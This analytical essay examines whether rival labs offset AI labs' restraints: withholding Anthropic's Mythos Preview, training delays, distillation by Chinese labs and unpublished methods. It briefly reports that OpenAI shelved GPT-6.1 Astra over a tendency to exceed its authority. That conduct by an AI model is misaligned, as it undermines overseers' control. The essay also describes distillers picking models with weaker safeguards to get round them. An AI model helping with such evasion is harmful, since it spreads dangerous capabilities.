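No capability that Anthropic's delay has held back could have appeared by December 2026. If pretraining takes about three months, a run that began in November would have ended in February 2027, with reinforcement learning and safety tests still to come, and a run that begins in January would end in April. Outsiders can make the first useful comparison some time after that, when Anthropic's model is finished and they can see whether OpenAI or Google reached the same level first. They will also need to know when each lab had the capability internally and when Anthropic would have started without the delay.

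OpenAI has suggested one measure that doesn't depend on release dates. According to thezvi, it published figures on how the perplexity of its pretrained models has improved over time and called on other labs to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A pause might appear as a flat stretch in the figures. The figures wouldn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning, and outsiders would have to trust the labs' numbers.

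The pauses of 2026 are also too short to test whether followers depend on the leader. In the example with *δ* at 0.08, if all the leading labs stopped for six weeks, a dependent follower would end up only about two days further behind than an independent one, because learning from the leader fades slowly at first. That difference is too small to detect when estimates of the Chinese lag differ by months. To measure the dependence, the leading labs would have to stop together for most of a year, and none has stopped its frontier training for nearly that long.

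## Not releasing a finished model: whether rivals of similar strength fill the gap

When a lab withholds a finished model, a peer may already have an equivalent running on its own servers and only need to put it on sale. Even a well-equipped rival would have to do its own training first to make up for a delayed training run. Withholding a release may therefore be the easiest of the four restraints for a peer to replace, depending on how far the lab holds the model back and what people wanted it for.

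### Four states of a finished model

| State | Who can use the model | What the lab holds back |
|---|---|---|
| shelved | nobody | all outside use, and the model's help with the lab's own research |
| internal | the lab's staff | all outside use |
| open to selected outsiders | staff and approved organisations | use by everyone else |
| open to the public | anyone the lab accepts as a customer | only what the safeguards block |

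In the last state, the public rarely gets everything the model can do. A lab can make the public version refuse requests that an approved customer's version would carry out, so one model can be in two states at once for different purposes.

A lab that finishes a model has already advanced the state of the art, even if it keeps the model from the public. If it shelves the model entirely, the successor may come later because the lab can't use the model to help build it. If the lab uses the model internally, it gets that help while its rivals don't.

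If the withheld model speeds up the lab's research by a fraction *g* compared with the best model its rivals can use, the lab gains about *g* × *h* days on them over *h* days of exclusive use. If *g* were 10 per cent (an invented figure), Anthropic would have gained ten or eleven days in the 105 days between its staff's first use of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled doesn't give a value for *g*, because *g* covers only the help that rivals couldn't get from their own models. Tech Trenches reports that METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, but OpenAI and Google use AI in their research too. *g* falls to zero once a rival has an equivalent model in-house, which may be weeks before anybody releases one.

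While a lab holds back a finished model, it sells a worse product than it could, and some customers will switch to rivals. With less revenue, the lab will eventually buy fewer chips, so it could also lose its technical lead if the hold lasts very long.

### How Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, describes Mythos Preview as the first model since GPT-2 that its developer at first kept from the public altogether. Anthropic had a much more specific worry than OpenAI had in 2019. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a break-in, with little human help. thezvi thought that selling it to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers a way into every major operating system and browser.

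Some partner companies had the model in March, soon after Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with the announcement on 7 April, giving selected organisations access for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how the programme grew. The twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, could use the model to search their own code and open-source software for flaws. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic didn't name, also got access. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

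Selected access was not watertight. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that a shortage of chips, as well as safety, probably shaped the decision not to release the model. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent tools, and its service had been less reliable than large businesses want. If Anthropic couldn't have served the model to the public in April anyway, part of the delay was due to limited capacity rather than restraint.

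### How soon OpenAI had an equivalent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model when the company began using Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI recorded three complete runs in ten for that model, matching Mythos Preview's first result.

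If this makes GPT-5.5 a substitute for Mythos Preview in network attacks, the replacement time depends only on the starting date.

| Starting date | What happened | Days until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview | 58 |
| some time in March | launch partners began using it | 23 to 53 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced it | 16 |

The public probably would not have got the model on 24 February, because a lab normally tests a model for some weeks between first internal use and release. A release in March or early April is more plausible, which gives a replacement time of two to eight weeks. If the chip shortage would have delayed the release until late April, the replacement time was zero. The replacement time was shorter for OpenAI's own staff than for the public, because they had GPT-5.5 before its release.

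Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the two models could differ a good deal and still get the same score. The test networks also had no active defenders, so the test may not distinguish a model that could beat a real security team from one that couldn't.

The accuracy of the 23 April date also depends on how closely the version of GPT-5.5 a user could get matched the version AISI tested. Mosk notes that the public version restricts high-risk cyber uses, and that OpenAI offers a less restricted version only to vetted security professionals. AISI's score measures what GPT-5.5 can do when it attempts the attack. A customer whose version refused would have had no substitute on that date, however capable the underlying model was. The date is therefore more accurate for vetted professionals than for ordinary users or criminals,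 unless the latter could get round the safeguards.

GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker on other cyber tests. ExploitBench, which CAISI uses, measures the share of attack goals a model achieves by writing working exploits. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. In an academic test built from 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. So by 23 April OpenAI may have had a replacement for Mythos Preview for getting through a network, but not for writing exploits.

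Outside security, the answer again varies with the task. R&D World reproduces the scores that Anthropic published in April, when GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were already on the market:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 77.8 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad mathematics) | 97.6 | 95.2 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 94.5 | 92.8 | 94.3 |

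These figures suggest that programmers lost a lot by having to wait for Mythos Preview, while people with science questions lost almost nothing. But scores on the last two tests are close to the maximum, so they would not show any advantage on harder problems. The scores also come from Anthropic itself.

Sources disagree about how far ahead Anthropic was overall. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from Anthropic's capability scores that the length of task a model can handle doubled nearly three times in the two months between Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos Preview. But this compares two Anthropic models, not Anthropic with its rivals. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, describes an analysis in which the writer Ramez Naam put different labs' models on one scale and found that Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead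 of them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the analysis meant much. thezvi thought the comparison between labs was meaningful but that Mythos Preview was still a break in Anthropic's own trend.

Both findings can be right, because a lab that makes eight months of progress in two months has an eight-month lead only if it started level with its rivals. The comparison between labs matters for replacement time, and it is consistent with a partial substitute arriving within weeks.

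### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei gave his own estimate in October, in a reply to a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI. He wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He said this was one of nine decisions that had hurt the company commercially.

Measured by the network test, Anthropic would have been 58 days ahead of GPT-5.5 if it had released Mythos Preview when its staff got it. Instead, it gave the public a model of that class 47 days after GPT-5.5 came out. By this rough measure, the hold used up Anthropic's whole lead and put it behind. Its lead in programming was probably longer, so there it may have given up only "a significant chunk". Either way, Anthropic gave up a lead in what it could sell, while its research continued with help from Mythos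 Preview.

Amodei has an interest in claiming both a long lead, which makes Anthropic look good, and a large sacrifice, which answers the critic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but adds that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see. A chip shortage would be one such circumstance. Anthropic also had other models to sell in the meantime. Mosk dates the public release of Opus 4.7 to 16 April and Opus 4.8 to 28 May.

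### What the wait bought defenders

If a peer can offer the same capability within weeks, the value of holding a model back depends on what defenders do in those weeks. Mosk's study is the best evidence on this. It uses public records of software flaws, which list the date, the affected company and usually the finder's name. Mosk compares Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models, between October 2025 and September 2026. Mosk uses the change in the Chinese firms' disclosures to estimate how the Glasswing firms' disclosures would have changed without Mythos Preview.

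The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 more flaws per firm each month on top of the earlier 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their previous level. Companies' own security teams accounted for about 4 published flaws per firm each month before access and 32 afterwards. Mosk found no sign that vendors took longer to fix the flaws.

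These figures measure the value of access to the model, not the value of the head start. Chinese firms couldn't use GPT-5.5 either, and they still couldn't use Anthropic's models after June, so the comparison still shows an advantage long after other American companies had caught up. The Glasswing firms' relative increase was about 43 per cent in March, 27 per cent in April and 68 per cent in May. The largest increases came later, after Anthropic had widened the programme.

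A second comparison is closer to the question. Mosk compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large companies outside China that were not in the programme at its launch but could buy GPT-5.5 from 23 April. The comparison stops in May, before any of the 26 could have joined. The Glasswing firms disclosed about 40 per cent more, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 per cent fewer to roughly twice as many. The head start probably helped, but it isn't clear from this comparison how much.

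Mosk's estimate may also miss part of the benefit, because companies disclose flaws some time after finding them. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate is only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. In the summer, the firms probably disclosed some flaws they had found in the spring. Given these numbers, a few weeks, or even the full 105 days, may be too short to fix everything a model like this finds.

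The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure was 1.4 per cent before the launch, and it then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. Spreading the same number over 120 per cent more disclosures would lower the share to about 0.6 per cent without any drop in attacks. Mosk shows fairly convincingly that publishing so many more flaws did not help attackers. Mosk also finds that far fewer of the disclosed flaws were already under attack when they became public, and takes this as a sign that defenders were reaching flaws first. That is plausible, but the records don't show whether users installed the fixes or how many break-ins the programme prevented.

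### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to the list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI shelved a version of a model, however, and kept most of what had gone into it. It continued to use the base model, the network as pretraining leaves it, for further training. A model's tendency to exceed its authority can come from the later stages of training, which a lab can repeat from the same base without paying for another pretraining run. OpenAI also released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that came close to Astra. Astra 6.2 was out by late November. If it is at least as capable as the shelved version, as its number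 suggests, the public waited about two months at most for a replacement, which came from OpenAI rather than a competitor.

Outsiders can calculate how long rivals took to match Mythos Preview, but not GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but published its scores and let AISI test it, so anyone could see when a rival reached the same level. When a lab shelves a model without publishing comparable results, outsiders have nothing to compare rivals' models with. They can't tell, for example, whether Google's Gemini 4 Argon equals GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released.

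### Anthropic's hold on general releases

Anthropic's latest hold raises the same problem. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei, in the 30 November essay announcing the training delay, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards were too weak. Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

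The hold is narrower than the headlines suggest. Tech Trenches points out that it covers only some newer models and that Anthropic kept releasing the products customers were paying for, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the essay. Because the pause is on general release, Anthropic could also still offer a new model to selected partners, as it did with Glasswing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

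Customers who want something newer than Fable 5.2 can go to OpenAI or Google. Freedom Bunker reports that Google says Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranks first on the Artificial Analysis index for coding agents. That makes Neon a serious rival to the models Anthropic sells, though not necessarily to those it hasn't released.

### The 14-day wait

In the same essay, Amodei announced that the lab would wait 14 days before using a finished model for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", as Lotz quotes it. During those two weeks, the lab can still use the model internally for safety, alignment and security work.

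This is a big change from how Anthropic handled Mythos Preview. *joanv's shortform* infers from the model's system card (its accompanying safety report) that Anthropic checked the model's alignment within 24 hours before letting staff use it for agentic work.

The wait can delay the frontier, unlike a hold on public release, but probably not by much. Let *s* be the fraction by which the new model speeds up research compared with the lab's previous one. After a wait of *w* days the lab is *ws* days' work behind, measured at its old pace, and from then on it works at 1 + *s* times that pace. So

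$$\text{delay} = \frac{w\,s}{1+s}$$

If the new model makes research 10 per cent faster, a 14-day wait delays later models by little more than a day. Even if it doubles the speed of research, the delay is a week. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would delay later models by five to eight days in the first case and 30 to 45 in the second. A waiting period therefore has little effect while AI speeds up research modestly, but a large effect if AI starts to drive research, which is when Amodei wants it to work.

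As with a skipped training run, a voluntary wait can delay the frontier only until the nearest peer that doesn't wait catches up. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't slow that work at Google, and outsiders can't confirm that it slows Anthropic. Tech Trenches objects that nobody checks the 14 days or publishes a record of which jobs used the new model, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

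### Whether this is the easiest restraint for peers to replace

The argument that a rival of similar strength fills the gap is that it has already paid for its own model. OpenAI didn't need to build GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview, and sixteen days would have been far too short to do so. OpenAI released the substitute on its own schedule.

That argument works when two labs are close in ability and both are willing to sell the capability. It is weaker when the lab that holds back has a real lead, because a peer cannot release a capability it lacks. In the spring, OpenAI's public model was still far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The argument is also weaker when the lab withholds a model because it is dangerous, since a peer that reaches the same capability faces the same danger and may hold back for the same reason. OpenAI did sell GPT-5.5, but it restricted the uses that had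 led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

Users may also want this particular model. Mosk's results suggest how much difference access can make to independent researchers, who search other companies' software for flaws and earn a reward for each valid report. These researchers could use GPT-5.5 and other public models, but not Mythos Preview. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They stayed in business largely by moving to software that Mythos Preview had not yet searched. Some of the decline may reflect the size of the companies' security teams rather than the quality of the model, so the results don't cleanly compare Mythos Preview with its public rivals.

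Who gets the substitute depends on whether the rival's safeguards are weaker or stronger than those of the lab that holds back. If they are weaker, criminals may get the capability as soon as the rival releases its model, and the first lab's caution protects people only until then. Customers notice such differences. According to Constantin, Amodei says that Anthropic's biology safeguards are strict enough that biologists joke about them, and that competitors use this against the company when they sell to the same customers. If the rival's safeguards are stronger, the substitute may refuse work that the withheld model would have done for a legitimate security researcher. Followers lose the chance to learn from the withheld model's answers, because the public can't use it.

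## Not releasing a finished model: what weaker labs lose when they cannot learn from it

A weaker lab may lose more by not being able to learn from a withheld model than by not being able to use it, because imitating what a stronger model does takes far fewer resources than discovering how to do it. How much the lab loses depends on how much of its progress comes from other labs' releases, and on whether someone else releases a model that is just as good to learn from.

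### How distillation works

A follower that wants to distil a rival's model goes through four steps:

1. It collects a large set of tasks, such as programming jobs or mathematics problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, with the working where it can get it.
3. It throws out the bad answers. Programs are easy to check, because the follower can run them.
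4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's text piece by piece, as in pretraining.

With enough examples, the student starts to handle new problems in the teacher's way. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains why this saves compute. The leading labs have no better model to imitate, so they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model finds solutions by trial and error. American firms now use more than half of their compute for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A weaker lab can skip much of that search by training on the solutions a leading lab's model has already found.

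A weaker lab can train its own model on a stronger model's answers without having the stronger model's weights or knowing how it was trained. But it needs a steady supply of those answers, so withholding the stronger model from release matters. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the result depends partly on how many answers the weaker lab can get and how much compute it has for training.

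Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of service. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported this.

A released model can help a follower in other ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to guide reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, used Claude to help build training environments and to work on model design. A follower that loses access to a new model therefore loses help with its research as well as outputs to train on.

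### How much compute it saves

Some of the best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI reports the scores as percentages. AIME and MATH are benchmarks of competition mathematics, and GPQA is a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights in use at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
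| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, largest | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Distillation reduced the pretraining compute that the student models needed to reach a given score, by several times on GPQA and by a hundred times or more on MATH. Small students can evidently learn the routines for solving MATH problems, but they may be too small to store the facts that GPQA requires. OpenAI's "mini" models, smaller versions of its main ones, are similarly weak at recalling knowledge. Size must also matter for difficult reasoning, because the smallest student does far worse than the largest on AIME, which is harder than MATH.

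A follower that wants a generally capable model can't count on the MATH figure. Epoch AI bases its guess of a severalfold saving on broader evidence, including Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Epoch AI treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit because Olmo 3's developers also used techniques other than distillation.

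The student model still has to be fairly large, and somebody has to pay for its pretraining. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers targeted but poorly elsewhere. A follower that wants a model to reason well in many settings probably still needs to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Losing the teacher would therefore slow a follower down, but the follower would keep much of what it needs to continue.

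### Other advantages of trailing

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider who stays close behind another meets less wind. Drafting includes distillation, but a follower also learns which directions are worth pursuing. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* describes a pattern in which OpenAI or Anthropic launches a model with a new ability and Chinese equivalents arrive four to six months later. The Chinese labs can skip many dead ends because they have seen a working product.

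Labs that wait can also buy training material for less. Frontier labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement learning environments (simulated workplaces or problem sets with automatic marking). According to ChinaTalk, the sellers often offer them to more buyers months later at a much lower price. A lab that waits can spend the savings on chips.

A hold on public release affects these advantages very unevenly:

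| What the follower gains by trailing | Effect of a hold on public release |
|---|---|
| answers to train on | delays it |
| a strong model to help with research | delays it |
| a finished product to study | delays it |
| proof that a direction works | delays it only if the lab keeps its results quiet |
| cheaper datasets and environments | little or none, since sellers can cut prices anyway |
| rumours, new staff, stolen secrets | little or none |

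Mythos Preview is an example of the fourth row, because every other lab could learn what was possible from its published scores. An estimate of the total value of drafting to followers will therefore overstate what they lose when a lab doesn't release a model.

### How many months distillation is worth

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on its Capabilities Index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months for open-weight models, using METR's data on the length of tasks models can handle. These figures describe how far behind followers are with distillation, so working out how much distillation helps them also requires an estimate of how far behind they would be without it.

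According to ChinaTalk's account, the think tank IFP expects the Americans' 16-fold advantage in compute alone to give them a 13-month lead. Based on the available evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, IFP estimated that Chinese labs use distillation to win back about 6.5 months, or half, of that lead.

By IFP's figures, each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, so winning back 6.5 months is equivalent to having four times the compute. Epoch AI also guesses that the saving is severalfold, but both estimates rely on the same DeepSeek experiments, so their agreement adds little. It is more encouraging that the remaining 6.5 months nearly match the seven-month lag Epoch AI measures from test scores.

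The match is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI's figure measures the lag between releases. ChinaTalk adds about two months for the time American labs keep their models in-house, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. If the true lag is nine months and compute alone would produce a lag of 13, all forms of drafting together recover only four months. The 6.5-month figure can still be right if the Americans have some other advantage, such as better researchers, that would put them 15 or 16 months ahead without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months.

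Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives a similar estimate in the Hindustan Times article. The article puts the Chinese lag at three to six months, and Khan thinks it could almost double without distillation.

Several specialists think Washington exaggerates how much distillation matters. Chan told a congressional committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that R1's gain in efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot developed its own method for running swarms of agents. It argues that ending distillation would slow Chinese labs but not stop them. These points are consistent with an estimate that distillation shortens the labs' lag by about six months, since a lab that would be 13 months behind without it is still doing impressive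 work.

Interconnected, a technology blog, argues that distillation matters mostly to independent Chinese labs, because the big technology companies have plenty of their own data. As evidence, it noted that Anthropic hadn't caught any of the big companies doing it, but Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had measured.

### What Anthropic says it found

Anthropic has published two sets of figures on how many exchanges (a request and Claude's reply) Chinese labs obtained through fraudulent accounts. The daily averages in the table are Anthropic's September totals divided by the number of days they cover.

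| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
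| MiniMax | 13 million | no total given | – | – |

Between the two reports, Anthropic wrote to American senators about Alibaba. The letter cited nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September count for May to July is five times as high. The campaign may have grown quickly, since Anthropic puts its peak at nearly three million exchanges a day, or Anthropic may have later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

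These are one company's claims about its competitors, and it has a stake in them. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and AI Under Heaven notes that the company wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. Anthropic can count the requests that reach its servers, but it can less easily tell what another lab did with the replies. Some of the replies were probably not training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them.

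The three labs accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations. Several leading Chinese labs have since disputed that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, but disputing that is different from denying that they distilled Claude. The American government backs the charge. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the FBI and two other agencies named six Chinese companies in an alert on 8 September, accusing them of systematically mining American models since 2024. The agencies may have relied in part on what the American labs told them.

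If the counts are roughly right, followers were getting far more data than a successful distillation requires. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1, and Alibaba's reported total is nearly 190 times that.

### What hidden reasoning and detection can do

A lab can release a model and still make it harder for competitors to learn from. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers and use automated filters to spot attempts at distillation. The Hindustan Times article reports that Anthropic has also begun charging for suspicious requests that Claude refuses, and that its measures may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue.

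ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic says the measures have so far cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. At OpenAI, testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Anthropic still expects attackers to find ways round its safeguards.

Even a 99 per cent cut might leave followers with enough to learn from. A campaign as large as Alibaba's would still yield 1.5 million exchanges, nearly twice the number DeepSeek used for R1. Those exchanges would be less useful than DeepSeek's examples, however, because DeepSeek could choose its own and had R1's complete reasoning.

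Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. When a problem has a one-word answer, competitors can learn little from the answer alone. Programming is harder to protect because customers must receive the code, which is itself valuable training material. Chinese labs are closest to American labs in programming, which is also where, in ChinaTalk's view, they have learned most from American models.

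Refusing dangerous requests gives even less protection. Anthropic says its research found that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from a teacher model's answers on unrelated subjects, because it learns the teacher's general reasoning skills. The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. A lab that releases a model but blocks its riskiest uses, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, may therefore still help weaker labs build models that can be used in those ways.

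By November there were signs that the Chinese labs were falling further behind. Tom's Hardware put the gap at up to nine months and reported that DeepSeek was struggling with the new defences. The defences may have contributed to the gap, but nobody has separated their effect from those of two other causes. The United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu AI had reportedly postponed releases because it lacked chips. American labs had also released much stronger models in the same months.

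Withholding a model is cruder but more reliable than any of these measures. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which the general public can use.

### When all the leading labs hold models back

Suppose all the American labs kept every new model in-house for an extra six months of testing while continuing their research at full speed. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs wouldn't gain much from the delay, because they would also have to wait six months longer to learn from each new model. It expects the true gap between them to hold, and perhaps to widen.

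The equation from *Agreements Have a Clock* makes the argument easier to test. If the follower can learn only from released models, and the leader holds each one for *h* months, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a + \delta\,(F_{\text{released}} - F_B)$$

With the earlier example's numbers (a leader's speed of 1, *a* at 0.5 and *δ* at 0.08), the follower now settles 6.25 months behind the best *released* model. That model is itself *h* months behind the leader's best. Hence

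$$\text{true gap} = h + \frac{1-a}{\delta} = h + 6.25$$

If the leader used to release its models at once and now holds them for six months, the true gap eventually grows from 6.25 months to 12.25. The gap between the two sides' public models ends up where it began. On the way there, though, the public gap gives a badly misleading picture:

| Months since the hold began | Leader's public lead | Leader's true lead |
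|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 18 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| eventually | 6.25 | 12.25 |

For the first six months the leader releases nothing, and the follower comes within six weeks of the leader's best public model. Newspapers would report that China had almost caught up, even though the true gap was wider than before. If the hold lasted longer than 8.7 months, the follower would have the best public model for a while. A government that judged the policy by public rankings would probably abandon it just before its benefits began.

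These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and they are based on an assumption that favours the argument, which is that the follower learns from the leader only through released models. If it also learns from rumours, new staff or cheaper datasets, holding models back slows it less.

The argument also requires that lost revenue not slow the leader's research. ChinaTalk accepts that American labs would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

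A more interesting objection is that followers may become better researchers once they have nobody to copy. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to one Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven, he thought distillation could keep closing the gap with Claude but would make Claude hard to surpass. According to another, he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Other labs that stop distilling, by choice or necessity, may put more effort into their own reinforcement learning. In the example, the follower's own research would have to run nearly twice as fast, at 0.98 instead of 0.5, to cancel the effect of the six-month hold. Labs short of chips would probably struggle to do that, at least within a year or two. The objection is stronger over a longer period, because a research team that has learned to work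 without copying keeps that skill after releases resume.

Followers would also keep whatever they had already learned. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the Chinese industry as a whole makes lasting gains from each generation of American models that its developers distil. Most Chinese labs publish the weights of their best models, so other labs can share in their gains. This helps the weaker Chinese labs catch up with the strongest one, but the strongest still has nobody new to learn from.

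### When only one lab holds back

Most of this effect disappears if a single lab acts alone. Suppose the lab that holds back is *L* months ahead of its nearest peer, and the peer releases its models at once. Followers can use the peer's model instead, so

$$\text{extra wait for an equally good teacher} = \min(h, L)$$

If the lab leads by one month, holding its model back for six months makes followers wait only one month longer. In the example, the true gap grows from 6.25 to 7.25 months, rather than to 12.25. If the lab isn't in front, followers lose nothing, except in any skill at which its model is unusually good.

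Weaker labs do switch to another model when they have trouble learning from the first. Anthropic describes how Zhipu AI, before releasing its model GLM 5.3, tried to learn cyber skills from Fable, the best Claude model the public could use. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu AI eventually gave up on it, but the safeguards didn't keep the company from learning the skill elsewhere. Its staff turned to the leading model of another American lab and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade that model's answers. According to Anthropic, they chose these two models because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

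Weaker labs also switch quickly between models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Moving to a competitor's model would probably not take much longer, especially since the American agencies say that the six companies they named have mined ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as well as Claude.

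One lab's restraint can still matter where its model is much better than the others. *L* varies from skill to skill, and followers target particular skills. The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February targeted what it calls Claude's "most differentiated capabilities", including programming and the use of software tools. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a follower could soon learn general skills from GPT-5.5 instead, but had to wait longer for an equally good teacher of exploit writing.

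A joint delay would have to cover more than the two or three leading companies. In the November rankings that Tom's Hardware cites, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to wait but Meta didn't, Chinese labs would still have a better model than their own to learn from.

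## Not publishing methods

Not publishing methods costs a lab the least money of the four restraints, because customers rarely need to know how a model was made. Labs mostly do it to protect a commercial advantage. Whether competitors can replace a withheld method depends on which method it is.

### Recipe, result and effort

A lab can keep three different things to itself:

- The recipe is how to make the model: the design, the training data, the procedure and the many settings that have to be right.
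- The result is the fact that an approach works, and how well.
- The effort is the fact that the lab is working on the problem at all.

Labs often disclose a result without the method behind it, as OpenAI did when it showed o1 in September 2024. A lab can't hide a result for long while selling the model, because any competitor can buy access and test it. Hiding the result therefore means holding back the model too, and losing the revenue from it.

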